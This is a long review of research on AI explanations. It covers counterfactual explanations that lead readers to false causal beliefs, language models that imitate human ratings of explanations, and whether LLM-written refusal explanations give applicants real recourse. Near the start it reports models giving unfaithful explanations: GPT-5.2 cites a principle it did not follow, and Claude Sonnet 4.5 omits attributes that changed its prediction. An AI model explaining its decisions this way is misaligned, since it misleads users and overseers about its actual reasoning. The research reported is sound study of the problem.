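Suppose a language model predicts a high income for everyone who is married and has a degree, and a low income for everyone else. It gives this explanation of its prediction for a married graduate: "I predicted a high income because of her degree. Her marital status made no difference." The second sentence is false. An observer then predicts the model's answers for ten people who each differ from her in one respect. The observer would have expected a high income for all ten, but after reading the explanation expects a low income only for those without a degree.

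| What differs | People | Model's answer | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 5 | Low | High | Low |
| Different job | 3 | High | High | High |
| Unmarried | 2 | Low | High | High |

The explanation raises the number of correct predictions from three to eight, a normalized gain of 5/7, or 71 per cent. The whole gain comes from the sentence about the degree. The false sentence does not lower the score because the observer was already wrong about the two unmarried people. If all ten people had differed only in marital status, the explanation would have produced no gain. The score therefore depends on which cases the researchers include, as well as on what the explanation claims.

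An average over many explanations can hide errors in the same way. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 7.7 per cent of cases for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 let it continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so it had not been following that principle.

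In a similar case from their income task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its prediction for one person without mentioning race or marital status, but changed the prediction for a counterfactual in which these attributes differed. A reader of the explanation would have had no reason to expect this. Across the income task, however, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when race had changed than when it hadn't, so the case is not evidence that models generally hide the influence of race. A change in education made highly misleading explanations roughly one and a half times as likely.

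To find out whether race affected this person's prediction, one would have to change each attribute alone, as with the divorce and the new job in the Adult records, and repeat the runs in case the answer varies by chance. The counterfactual changed both race and marital status, so it can't separate their effects. The average gain and average error rate don't show what affected an individual prediction.

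## Salary predictions: what readers conclude about the world

A counterfactual explanation can be true of a model and still give readers a false belief about the world. Suppose a model predicts higher salaries for people who own an office plant, because better-paid people in its training data more often have an office to put one in. "If Tom had owned an office plant, the model would have predicted a higher salary" is then true, but buying a plant would not get Tom a raise. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether readers distinguish what would change the prediction from what would change the salary.

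### Advice for Tom

Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to imagine that a friend, Tom, wants to earn more and has come to them for advice. They randomly divided the participants into three groups. The first group (30 people) read only that a range of factors are related to salary, with no mention of AI. The second (31 people) read that an AI system uses such factors to predict whether someone earns at least £30,000 a year, and that it predicts Tom earns less. The third (32 people) read the same prediction along with a counterfactual explanation for each factor. According to one explanation, if Tom "had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted" a salary of at least £30,000.

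The experiment used nine features. Education level and working in the public or private sector plausibly affect pay. A smart watch and an office plant seem irrelevant. Expensive haircuts, expensive clothes, several skiing trips a year and a rented penthouse look more like results of a high salary than causes. The last feature was hours of sleep. Tešić and Hahn made up the features and the explanations, so there was no real classifier behind them.

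For each feature, people answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they would expect employees with the feature to have a higher salary, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature in the hope of increasing his salary. A sensible person might rate a penthouse high on the first question and low on the third, and people's answers followed this pattern.

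People who read the explanations were more willing to recommend action than either of the other groups. In both comparisons p was below .001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. The prediction alone had no detectable effect on recommendations (p = .74). On the first question, both AI groups gave higher ratings than the group without AI, but adding explanations to the prediction did not significantly increase the ratings further (p = .36).

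After reading the sentence about the plant, readers were more willing to recommend getting one, but not detectably surer that plant owners tend to earn more. This suggests they came to believe that having a plant raises pay, because a belief in mere correlation should have raised their answers to the first question too. The explanations made no significant difference for education and sector, which people were already willing to recommend. The effect came from the other seven features, most of which are unlikely to raise anyone's pay.

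The sentence names the AI system's prediction, but it still misled readers. The usual loan template, "You would have been approved", is less careful because it doesn't mention the model. Tešić and Hahn did not test a version that didn't mention the AI system, so naming it may have helped a little.

The mistake is also easier to make with a prediction than with a decision. The bank uses a model to decide whether the applicant gets the loan, so changing the model's output from rejection to approval would get her the loan. Tom's employer doesn't use the system to set his pay, so a higher predicted salary wouldn't change his real one.

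### Does a recommendation measure causal belief?

Tešić and Hahn inferred from participants' recommendations whether they believed a plant would cause a raise, rather than asking them directly. Other factors can also influence recommendations.

The most serious problem is that the two AI groups received different information. Tešić and Hahn told the prediction group that its members did not know how important each factor was to the system. The explanation group learned that each of the nine changes by itself would alter the prediction. This extra information might have had the same effect in another form, such as a list of the most influential features. The experiment therefore shows that these explanations changed people's advice, but not that the "if" wording caused the change.

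The questions also differ in that the first is about employees in general, while the recommendation and the explanation are both about Tom. A reader might reasonably think that the explanation reveals something about Tom's situation but little about everybody else's, and so change only the answer about him. The story encourages this, since people come across the AI system while looking for ways to help him.

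People's willingness to act depends on what the action requires of them as well as on what they believe. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, describe an earlier study of imagined loan refusals in which people were less willing to follow advice that required larger changes. An office plant is cheap, so someone who gives it a one-in-twenty chance of helping might recommend it anyway. The plant's price was the same for all three groups, so it cannot by itself explain why they differed, but because the price was low, a small change in belief could have produced a large change in advice.

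A p-value of .36 with about 30 people in each group is weak evidence that the explanations had no effect on the first question. Tešić and Hahn acknowledge that the experiment was too small for the modest effect it found. A significant result for one question and a non-significant result for the other also don't show that the explanations raised recommendations more than expectations. To show that, they would have had to compare the two increases directly.

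A clearer question would be "If Tom bought an office plant and nothing else about him changed, would his salary rise?" Still, a causal belief seems the best single explanation of the results, though its strength is harder to judge.

### A warning about correlation

The second experiment tested whether a warning would help. Its 271 participants were in six groups of 44 to 46, one with a warning and one without for each of the three original conditions. The explanation group's warning began "AI systems learn correlations in data". It went on to state that factors correlated with a higher salary do not necessarily cause it, and that the explanations likewise describe correlations the system has found. People saw it on a separate page and again before they answered the questions. The group without AI received a general reminder that correlation does not imply causation.

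The table gives the main comparisons for the recommendation question, from the appendix to the preprint by Tešić and Hahn.

| Groups compared | p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and no AI, both without warning | below .001 | Higher with the prediction |
| Explanation and prediction, both without warning | .02 | Higher with the explanation |
| Explanation with and without warning | .01 | Lower with the warning |
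| Explanation and prediction, both with warning | .63 | No detectable difference |
| Explanation and no AI, both with warning | .002 | Higher with the explanation |

(The paper's text attaches the .02 to the comparison in the first row, but the appendix lists it for the second.)

The main finding of the first experiment held in the larger groups when there was no warning. Explanations again raised recommendations above those of the prediction group without significantly raising expectations (p = .31). Unlike in the first experiment, the prediction alone also raised recommendations. People apparently become more willing to act on a feature once they learn that an AI system uses it, even if nobody tells them what would have changed the answer.

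The warning removed the detectable extra effect of the explanations, but not the effect of the AI system as a whole. People who had read both the explanations and the warning were still more willing to recommend action than people who had read nothing about AI. The appendix lists p-values but not average ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the original effect remained. People also answered right after reading the warning, which may have made it obvious which answers the researchers wanted. A customer may take less notice of a one-line warning at the bottom of a letter.

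Recommendations fell for almost all the features, including ones that may well help. The warning gives readers no way to distinguish a master's degree from an office plant, though ideally it would discourage only the plant.

The warning also treats the explanations as statements of association, but the sentence about Tom describes how the model's prediction depends on its inputs. Home ownership illustrated this difference in the loan example. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) similarly describes counterfactual explanations as based on correlations between the inputs and the predicted outcome. The following warning would be more accurate, though nobody has shown that it works better: "This describes how the system's prediction would change. It is not evidence that a plant would change Tom's salary."

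### Telling readers what an explanation leaves out

More recent work has tested related misunderstandings without repeating the salary experiments. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit limit. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important for the original score, much as a loan letter that names only income can make savings seem irrelevant. One participant still made this assumption after seeing a separate explanation from a chatbot that ranked the features.

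Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users why the explanation they are viewing cannot answer their question before showing them one that can. They tested it on 316 people using two other kinds of explanation: feature attributions, and curves showing how the score changes as one feature varies. People used the chatbot with two sample applicants, then answered questions about two new ones without it. The correct answer to some of these questions was that the explanation did not contain the information.

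| Help received | Feature attributions, correct (%) | Curves, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A short note with the explanation | 49.3 | 40.1 |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 61.5 | 49.2 |
| Chatbot that points out limits and adds the missing explanation | 76.0 | 72.0 |

People who used the chatbot with feature attributions also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to reply "cannot tell" to everything. But they spent about 50% longer on the study than people without a chatbot, which may explain some of the improvement.

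The experiment did not include counterfactuals, but it suggests why the warning about Tom only partly worked. People wanted to know how Tom could earn more, and the warning took away one answer without giving them another. Evidence about what raises salaries might have helped them more, but it would have to come from outside the model.

Counterfactuals may mislead readers less than some other explanations do. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), readers found counterfactuals harder to understand but were less likely to read unsupported information into them.

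### "If" and "because" in a drink-driving app

Counterfactual wording can encourage causal conclusions, and openly causal wording might do at least as much harm. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared the two, but they measured how well participants could predict the system, not what participants believed about the world. The 127 participants used an imaginary app, SafeLimit, which applies a standard formula to decide whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The formula uses the units of alcohol drunk, how long the person drank, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty.

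People first guessed whether the app would classify each of 40 drinkers as over the limit. After each guess, they saw the correct answer and a text that depended on their group. The counterfactual group might read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group would read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group only that he was over the limit. Everybody then judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations, and rated their satisfaction and trust.

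| Text | Correct predictions (%) | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4 | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0 | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactuals helped people predict the app, but their accuracy was less than five percentage points higher than that of people who saw only the outcome. The causal group came in between and did not differ significantly from either. People found counterfactuals much more satisfying and trustworthy than causal sentences, even though the two groups predicted the app about equally well. But the counterfactual group was not significantly more satisfied than the control group, which received no explanations. People's dislike of the causal sentences may therefore explain the gap in satisfaction as much as any appeal of the counterfactuals does.

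Warren and colleagues suggest that the causal sentence disappointed people because they could already see that John had drunk 4 units. The counterfactual added a second value, 3 units, which helped them locate the limit. The experiment therefore compared different amounts of information as well as different wordings.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared the two forms while keeping their content the same. For example, a driver was under the limit "because he drank on a full stomach", or would have been over it "if he had drunk on an empty stomach". The first experiment, with 177 people, covered drink-driving and the less familiar subject of chemical safety. People rated the counterfactuals as more helpful but predicted the app's decisions no better with them. In a second experiment, people made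 their own decisions instead of predicting the app's, and counterfactuals improved their accuracy more than causal explanations did. Counterfactuals can therefore help, but readers' ratings of helpfulness are a poor guide to when they do.

These findings are consistent with the salary experiments. Drinking more raises a person's blood alcohol, and SafeLimit uses a formula for this process, so a reader who takes the app's explanations as facts about the world will rarely be wrong. The same habit leads to bad advice when a system uses office plants to predict salary.

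Warren and colleagues also found that, between the first 40 drinkers and the second 40, people improved on questions about gender and stomach fullness, which are categories, but not on those about units, weight or duration, which are numbers. This happened whichever text they had read, so it isn't evidence that explanations work better for categories. The difference may have less to do with categories as such than with how many values a feature can take. The drinkers had 60 different durations and 36 different weights between them, but their stomachs were either full or empty. A reader who learns that a weight of 75 kg would have changed the answer still has to guess about 80 kg, while a reader who learns the same about an empty stomach has no other values to consider.

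In November 2026 Kenny and colleagues repeated the comparison with 14 language models in place of people. They used made-up data with unnamed features so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge of alcohol. Eight models reproduced the human order, with counterfactuals first, causal explanations second and no explanation last. That is more than expected by chance, since three conditions have six possible orders, but it is not a replication with people. The result also supports the ranking only for learning to predict outcomes, and doesn't show whether the explanations would mislead anyone about causes.

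### Ratings by people and by language models

Reader studies are expensive, so researchers would like to automate them. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (AAAI 2025), Domnich, Välja and colleagues trained language models to imitate people's ratings. They wrote 30 scenarios from the output of counterfactual search programs on the Adult income data, a diabetes dataset and others, altering some by hand to get a wider range of good and bad explanations. They had 206 people rate each scenario on eight criteria and, after removing ten unreliable respondents, sorted the average ratings into low, medium and high.

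The table shows how often Llama 3 70B chose the same category as people, before and after training on their ratings. It covers six scenarios that were not in the training data.

| Criterion | What people judged | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Does it explain how to reach a different outcome? | 50 | 88 |
| Feasibility | Are the suggested actions realistic? | 54 | 67 |
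| Consistency | Do its parts fit together? | 83 | 88 |
| Completeness | Is it enough to explain the outcome? | 33 | 75 |
| Trust | Would the changes bring about the outcome? | 50 | 50 |
| Understandability | Is the phrasing clear? | 92 | 100 |
| Fairness | Is it unbiased, without using sensitive features? | 67 | 100 |
| Complexity | Is the level of detail right? | 42 | 83 |

Overall agreement rose from 59 to 81 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 85 per cent comes from an easier test, in which the model had already seen people's ratings of the same scenarios on other criteria. Most of the criteria are correlated, so those ratings reveal part of the answer. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but this is a weak baseline for some criteria. For example, no scenario had an average understandability below 3.9 out of 6, so "low" was never the right answer. When imitating individuals,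 the model matched three of the four selected people about 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth only 66 per cent.

Even perfect agreement would not establish faithfulness, because neither the people nor the language model could consult the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to measuring faithfulness by people's judgments applies here too. A rater who sees only "If Tom had had a master's degree, the system would have predicted a higher salary" will give it the same score whether or not degrees affect the system's prediction. The hand-altered scenarios add to the problem because the changes they describe may no longer affect any classifier's answer.

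Two of the criteria can count against a true explanation. Trust measures whether people believe the changes would work, so the true sentence about the office plant should get a low score. Fairness penalizes explanations that mention sensitive features. If a model would have predicted a higher income for a man than for a woman with the same record, an explanation that discloses this will score worse than one that mentions only her working hours. A company that chose its explanations by these ratings would tend to hide the discrimination that an auditor most needs to see. Domnich and colleagues warn that optimizing explanations for a language model's preferences could produce text that the model rates highly but that doesn't help anyone.

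People sometimes notice that an explanation is wrong. In two further experiments by Celar and Byrne, the app gave incorrect decisions and explanations, and people found these less helpful for drink-driving than for chemical safety, presumably because they could recognize mistakes about alcohol from experience. But checking explanations against what they know of the world would also lead people to reject an accurate explanation of a model that had learned something absurd.

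Ratings are better suited to choosing between explanations already known to be true. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations in smart environments, researchers reminded participants before each scene that all the explanations were factually correct, then let them choose a causal explanation, a counterfactual one or none. A bank could do the same by first running its model on every proposed change, then asking readers only about the sentences that prove correct.

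## Benefit and access refusals: true reasons that do not lead to approval

An explanation can be true and still leave the reader no closer to approval. Suppose a family applying for public housing in the United States has more money than the rules allow and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. Under the federal regulations on eCFR, an agency must turn away a family with net assets above $100,000, a limit that changes with inflation. With some exceptions, it must also turn away a family that owns a suitable home and has the right to live in it and sell it.

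Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave this case to Gemma 4 12B, a small language model, along with the rules and the decision. The model wrote that the family's assets exceeded the $100,000 limit and cited the correct paragraph of the regulations. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse the application again because the family still owns the home.

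In the first loan model, either of two changes would have been enough for approval, so a letter that mentioned only one was incomplete but still useful. The family needs to make both changes, and it will be refused again if it follows an explanation that mentions only one.

In this study, a program makes each decision from exact rules, and the language model only writes the explanation. Anyone can therefore compute how any change would affect the decision, without having to interpret a neural network.

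### Which facts an explanation has to mention

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the refusal, whatever the rest of the application contains. To define it exactly, write D(x) for the decision on application x. A set of features S is sufficient if

D(y) = refuse for every application y with the same values as x on S.

S is a sufficient reason if it also has no smaller part that guarantees the decision. The family has two sufficient reasons, {assets} and {home}. The loan applicant has only one, {income, savings}, because neither amount guarantees a refusal without the other. Changing either income or savings is therefore a minimal change set for her, while the family's only minimal change set contains both assets and home.

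Some features record what the person is asking for. Arunkumar calls these goal features and holds them fixed. Recourse means something the affected person can change to get a different decision, so changing the request doesn't count. For example, a student whose application for a Pell grant fails might qualify for another kind of aid, but she still wouldn't get the Pell grant.

Now let Δ be the features that an explanation cites as reasons, leaving out any goal features. The explanation is recourse-valid if

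D(y) = approve for some application y that differs from x only in features from Δ.

To predict when this happens, take all the sufficient reasons, remove the goal features from each, and discard any set that contains another. Call the remaining sets R₁, …, Rₖ. As long as the goal features don't force a refusal by themselves,

the explanation is recourse-valid if and only if Δ ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i.

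The cited features that the person may change must include at least one from every independent reason. Mathematicians call this a hitting set.

| Features cited | Reason with no cited feature | Best result after changing them |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Home | Refused |
| Home | Assets | Refused |
| Assets and home | None | Admitted |

In the housing case, if the explanation cites only the assets, an applicant who acts on it still owns the home, and owning it guarantees a refusal whatever happens to the assets. The same argument applies to any reason that an explanation leaves out completely, so the result holds in general.

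Conversely, if no change to the cited features would lead to approval, the facts that stay the same guarantee the refusal by themselves, so they contain a sufficient reason from which the explanation cites nothing. Therefore, if an explanation cites something from every sufficient reason, some change to the cited features would lead to approval. For the family, citing both features is enough because its income is low enough and nothing else disqualifies it.

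Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues had already proved the general relation for classifiers in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), building on work from 1987 about diagnosing faults. Arunkumar adds the goal features and claims no new theory.

### Why one reason is rarely enough

An explanation that cites any one reason in full is recourse-valid if all the reasons share a feature, but no single reason is enough if they have no features in common. One can therefore study the rules to identify the refusals for which one reason is not enough, before a language model writes any explanations.

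Arunkumar did this for seven sets of rules, each converted into a small program with 5 to 10 features. Two come from examples for Cedar, a language for writing access rules, and two from Gatekeeper, which checks requests to run software on a computer cluster. The other three cover food assistance (SNAP), federal student aid and public housing. Both percentages in the table refer to refusals with at least two reasons once the goal is fixed.

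| Rules | Refusals with two or more reasons | No single reason is enough (%) | No recourse at all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, shared documents | 1,900 of 4,504 | 95 | 15 |
| Cedar, GitHub example | 16 of 336 | 0 | 0 |
| Gatekeeper, allowed software sources | 192 of 448 | 100 | 0 |
| Gatekeeper, privileged containers | 56 of 276 | 100 | 0 |
| Food assistance | 2,176 of 3,108 | 95 | 45 |
| Student aid | 3,246 of 3,428 | 99.8 | 70 |
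| Public housing | 2,204 of 2,292 | 100 | 86 |

The GitHub rules are the exception because all the reasons there include the person's role. For the rules on privileged containers, which have special rights on the machine that runs them, the result depends on the choice of goal. These rules apply only to new requests, so a user could avoid every violation by changing the request to an update. If that counted as recourse, any single reason would be enough, but no single reason is enough once the type of request is fixed.

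The last column counts refusals that applicants can't reverse, for example because they can't change their immigration status. These percentages give every combination of features equal weight, so an applicant with several serious disqualifications counts as much as one with none. They are therefore not estimates for real applicants, who probably have fewer reasons for refusal, though the study doesn't measure how many fewer.

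### What the language models wrote

From each set of rules, Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with one reason and 30 with several, making 420 cases. Fixing the goal left 24 of the 210 multi-reason cases with fewer than two reasons. Twenty language models wrote explanations, five for each prompt. Eleven small open models, with 8 to 21 billion parameters, explained all the cases. Four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, explained only the multi-reason cases.

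The standard prompt contained the request, the decision, the rules and an instruction to write two to four sentences for an internal log. Across all the main prompts, the models wrote 141,750 explanations. Another language model listed the features cited in each explanation, and a program then computed whether changing them could lead to approval. Arunkumar labelled 200 explanations by hand, and the labels matched the automated verdicts for 95 per cent of them.

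When a refusal had more than one reason, the small open models gave recourse in 23 to 70 per cent of cases, the larger open models in 44 to 97 per cent, and the frontier models in 92 to 99 per cent. The averages fall as the number of independent reasons rises, as the next table shows. The reasoning column covers four open models that worked through the case before answering.

| Independent reasons | Small open models (%) | Small open models, asked for every rule (%) | Open models with reasoning (%) | Frontier models (%) |
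|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 59 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| 3 | 33 | 71 | 92 | 98 |
| 4 or more | 12 | 43 | 76 | 84 |

Reasoning raised the four open models' scores on multi-reason refusals overall from 40–77 per cent to 89–99 per cent. When a refusal had four or more reasons, though, even good models often missed one of them. At low reasoning effort, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna each gave recourse in 76 per cent of these cases. At high effort, Sonnet reached 93 per cent and Luna 88, but Haiku only 78. The sample had only 34 such cases, so small differences between models mean little.

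The models also need the rules as input. Without them, Gemma 4 31B, the best open model, fell from 97 to 58 per cent overall and from 100 to 15 per cent on public housing. An agency that gives a language model only the application and the decision will get guesses about the grounds.

### Why checking for a true reason doesn't help

The obvious check on an explanation is whether it names a reason that the rule system reported. Arunkumar uses AUROC to measure how well this check picks out recourse-valid explanations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse scores higher on the check than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. A perfect check gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

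For the small open models, the check had an AUROC of 0.93 on refusals with a single reason, where naming the true reason is usually enough to give recourse. On refusals with several reasons, its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. This can happen even if the check never makes a mistake about which reasons are true. If 90 per cent of the explanations that give recourse name a true reason, and so do 90 per cent of those that don't, the check passes both groups at the same rate and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

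Gemma 3 12B named a reported reason in 88 per cent of its explanations of multi-reason refusals but gave recourse in only 23 per cent. Gemma 4 31B named a reported reason in 80 per cent and gave recourse in 97 per cent. Anyone who chose between them by checking for true reasons would wrongly pick Gemma 3 12B.

Citing only one reason in full didn't help either. Explanations that did so gave recourse 49 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those that cited no reason in full and 75 per cent for those that cited at least two. An explanation without a complete reason can still give recourse because a reason can contain several features, and changing one of them may be enough. For example, the food-assistance rules exclude a student who is enrolled at least half-time and meets no exemption. An explanation that cites only the enrolment is incomplete, but the student could remove this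 reason for refusal by dropping below half-time.

The small open models' main problem was poor distribution of facts across the reasons for refusal, more than a lack of relevant facts. Each model would have given recourse more often if it had cited the same number of facts, chosen at random from those belonging to any of the reasons. This is probably because the models tend to describe one reason thoroughly and then stop.

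### Asking a judge about the outcome

Companies often use one language model to judge another's text. Arunkumar gave three models the rules and had them rate explanations of refusals that had several reasons, on a scale from 1 to 5. One question was whether the stated reasons were true of the case. Another was whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts the explanation gave as reasons. The table gives the AUROC of each rating for predicting recourse validity.

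| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on them work? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

When asked about truth, the judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations a 4 or 5. Most of the reasons were true, so the problem was less the judges than the question, which was wrong for the purpose. Asking about the outcome worked very well with two of the judges but much less well with Qwen, so an agency should first test its judge on cases where it can compute the right answer.

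The judges also rated overall quality, and these ratings identified recourse almost as well as the outcome question did, partly because the judges answered the outcome question first. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate prompt, the AUROC of its quality ratings fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a test of complete justifications. In one example, two answers correctly reject a claim, but the first relies on a missed deadline and overlooks a valid waiver. The second recognizes the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. Across six language models, an average of 40.2 per cent of correct decisions had incomplete or inconsistent grounds. The best of 17 existing evaluators detected such decisions with an AUROC of only 0.58, and a model trained for the task reached 0.69. Human reviewers agreed with 84.2 per cent of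 the labels in a sample, so mistaken labels may explain some of the low scores.

A complete justification differs from recourse. Of the recourse-valid explanations that Arunkumar scored, 23 per cent were incomplete, because citing one feature from each reason is enough for recourse. But a complete explanation can be useless as advice if one of the reasons is a fact the applicant can't change.

### Prompts that lead to better explanations

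The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt asking for every rule or missing permission behind the refusal. This raised the share of explanations that gave recourse by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had started below 90 per cent. The frontier models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 points. The table shows the percentage of recourse-valid explanations for multi-reason refusals from three small models under several prompts.

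| Prompt | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the refusal | 40 | 23 | 31 |
| Tell the person exactly what to change | 34 | 25 | 29 |
| Name every rule | 79 | 84 | 55 |
| Explain, given the smallest change that works | 90 | 79 | 58 |
| Explain every reason, given a computed list | 98 | 99.7 | 87 |

Asking the models what the person should change made almost no difference. Prompting them to look for further reasons seems to have mattered more than prompting them to give advice. Telling them to address the applicant, with no length limit, helped nine of the 11 small models, mostly because it allowed longer answers. With the limit of two to four sentences, addressing the applicant changed the results for the three models in the table by no more than 4 points.

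For Gemma 3 12B, asking for every rule also lowered the share of cited facts that belonged to some reason from 90 to 75 per cent, so an applicant would have more irrelevant facts to worry about. Supplying the computed reasons avoids most of this trade-off. An agency that runs its own rule system can compute these reasons, and could just as well put them straight into a template.

Arunkumar notes that listing every reason for refusing access to a computer system could help an attacker probe its defences, but thinks that, on balance, it is better to disclose every reason when refusing benefits. A family told only one reason may spend months on a change that does not lead to approval.

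### From cited facts to working advice

Recourse validity is a lenient test because it requires only that some change to the cited features would work. An explanation that cites both the assets and the home passes, even if it also advises the family to sell the home and reduce its assets to $150,000. An explanation that listed every changeable feature would always pass, even though it would include the family's income, which is already acceptable. Arunkumar therefore also reports the share of cited facts that belong to a real reason.

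To test the advice itself, Arunkumar had a language model extract the changes each explanation proposed, then ran the rules on the changed application. When the three small models had to say exactly what to change, 81 to 86 per cent of their explanations proposed something usable. Between 25 and 34 per cent of the explanations were recourse-valid, but following the proposals would have led to approval in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases. Advice from recourse-valid explanations would have led to approval 59 to 64 per cent of the time, and other advice at most 2 per cent of the time.

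The gap was also wide when models wrote directly to the applicant. Across 13 models, the advice worked in 8 to 56 per cent of cases, while 37 to 95 per cent of the explanations were recourse-valid. Nobody checked by hand how accurately the language model had extracted the proposed changes, so these figures are less certain than the main results.

As with the loan applicants, changing one feature can affect another. A family that sells its home receives money for it, which could keep its assets above the limit.

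Many refusals in the benefit systems have no remedy. When Arunkumar held both the goal and the unchangeable facts fixed, only 33 of the 90 sampled multi-reason benefit refusals had a possible remedy. The frontier models gave recourse in most of those, but 33 cases are too few for a precise estimate. When a refusal has no remedy, a language model should tell the applicant that no change would help, but the study doesn't measure whether the models do this.

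There is no evidence yet from real applicants, but Arunkumar had six small language models play the applicant and choose which facts to change. The models chose facts that covered every reason for the refusal in 1 to 4 per cent of trials after reading an explanation with one true reason, and in 11 to 96 per cent after reading all the reasons. People may be more likely than these models to ask whether there are other reasons, but nothing in the one-reason explanation would prompt them to.

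### Reasons inside learned classifiers

The hitting-set result applies to any classifier, including one trained on past loans. The reasons for such a classifier's decisions are hard to find because nobody wrote them down. In the 2020 study, Ignatiev and colleagues computed every sufficient reason for the decisions of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The average decision had 1.8 reasons on one lending dataset and 59.2 on German credit data.

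An answer with 59 sufficient reasons may take fewer than 59 changes to alter, because the reasons can overlap. If changing one feature is enough, that feature must belong to every sufficient reason. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) studied 3,755 predictions by boosted trees and the same number by small neural networks. For both, the median minimal change involved a single feature. In at least half of these cases, therefore, the reasons share a feature, as they do in the GitHub rules, and citing any one reason in full would give recourse by including that feature.

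But a full reason contained 9 features on average for the boosted trees and 20 for the networks. A letter that listed only four could easily omit the one whose change would lead to approval. That feature might also be one the applicant cannot control, such as age, because the researchers allowed every feature to vary.

The same study distinguishes changes that make a new answer possible from changes that guarantee it. After finding a change that works, the researchers' program identifies which other features must keep their current values. For the family, giving up the home and reducing its assets guarantees admission only if its income stays low enough and no disqualifying history appears. For the boosted trees, an average of 58 per cent of the features could take any value without undoing the new answer. The average for the networks was only 17 per cent, so an applicant assessed by a network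 would have to keep many more features unchanged.

These computations take much longer as models grow. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, review proofs that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for one decision tree, and harder still for neural networks. In the 2026 study by Ignatiev and colleagues, the networks had at most 1,121 parameters, and the computation took about a third of a second per prediction. For image classifiers with tens of millions of parameters, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports around an hour per image. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) confirms that the necessary verification programs still can't handle state-of-the-art networks.

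In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) examined how refused credit applicants could get approved, ruling out impossible changes such as becoming younger. The table gives their results for boosted trees.

| Dataset | No possible remedy (%) | One feature is enough (%) | Two or more must change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 53.1 | 25.3 | 21.6 |
| German credit | 11.8 | 68.2 | 20.0 |
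| Give Me Some Credit | 11.5 | 76.0 | 12.5 |

The share of refused applicants who have no remedy depends on the model as well as the data. With logistic regression on the home equity data, the share was only 22.2 per cent.

Cheon and colleagues then tested the common practice of listing the four features with the highest SHAP scores. For boosted trees on the home equity data, 82.3 per cent of the lists contained no feature that would have led to approval if changed alone. Much of this was unavoidable, since about three quarters of the applicants had no such feature. When an applicant had one, the list included it about 70 per cent of the time. This test is stricter than recourse validity in one respect, because a list fails if its features would lead to approval only when changed together.

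Cheon and colleagues propose scoring and ranking features by the share of possible changes to each feature that lead to approval. In their example, an applicant with three existing loans would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. A feature that helps only at one unusual value would get a low score, although it would pass a test of recourse validity, which requires only one change to work.

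A bank can often test a refusal letter without computing the sufficient reasons, by changing only the features the letter cites and running the classifier on each version of the application. One approval proves that the letter is recourse-valid, provided that the bank kept the customer's request the same. Otherwise, approval for a tenth of the requested loan might count as a solution. If the classifier refuses every version the bank tries, the letter may still be valid, because a feature such as income has too many possible values to test them all.

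## What the law asks a refusal notice to say

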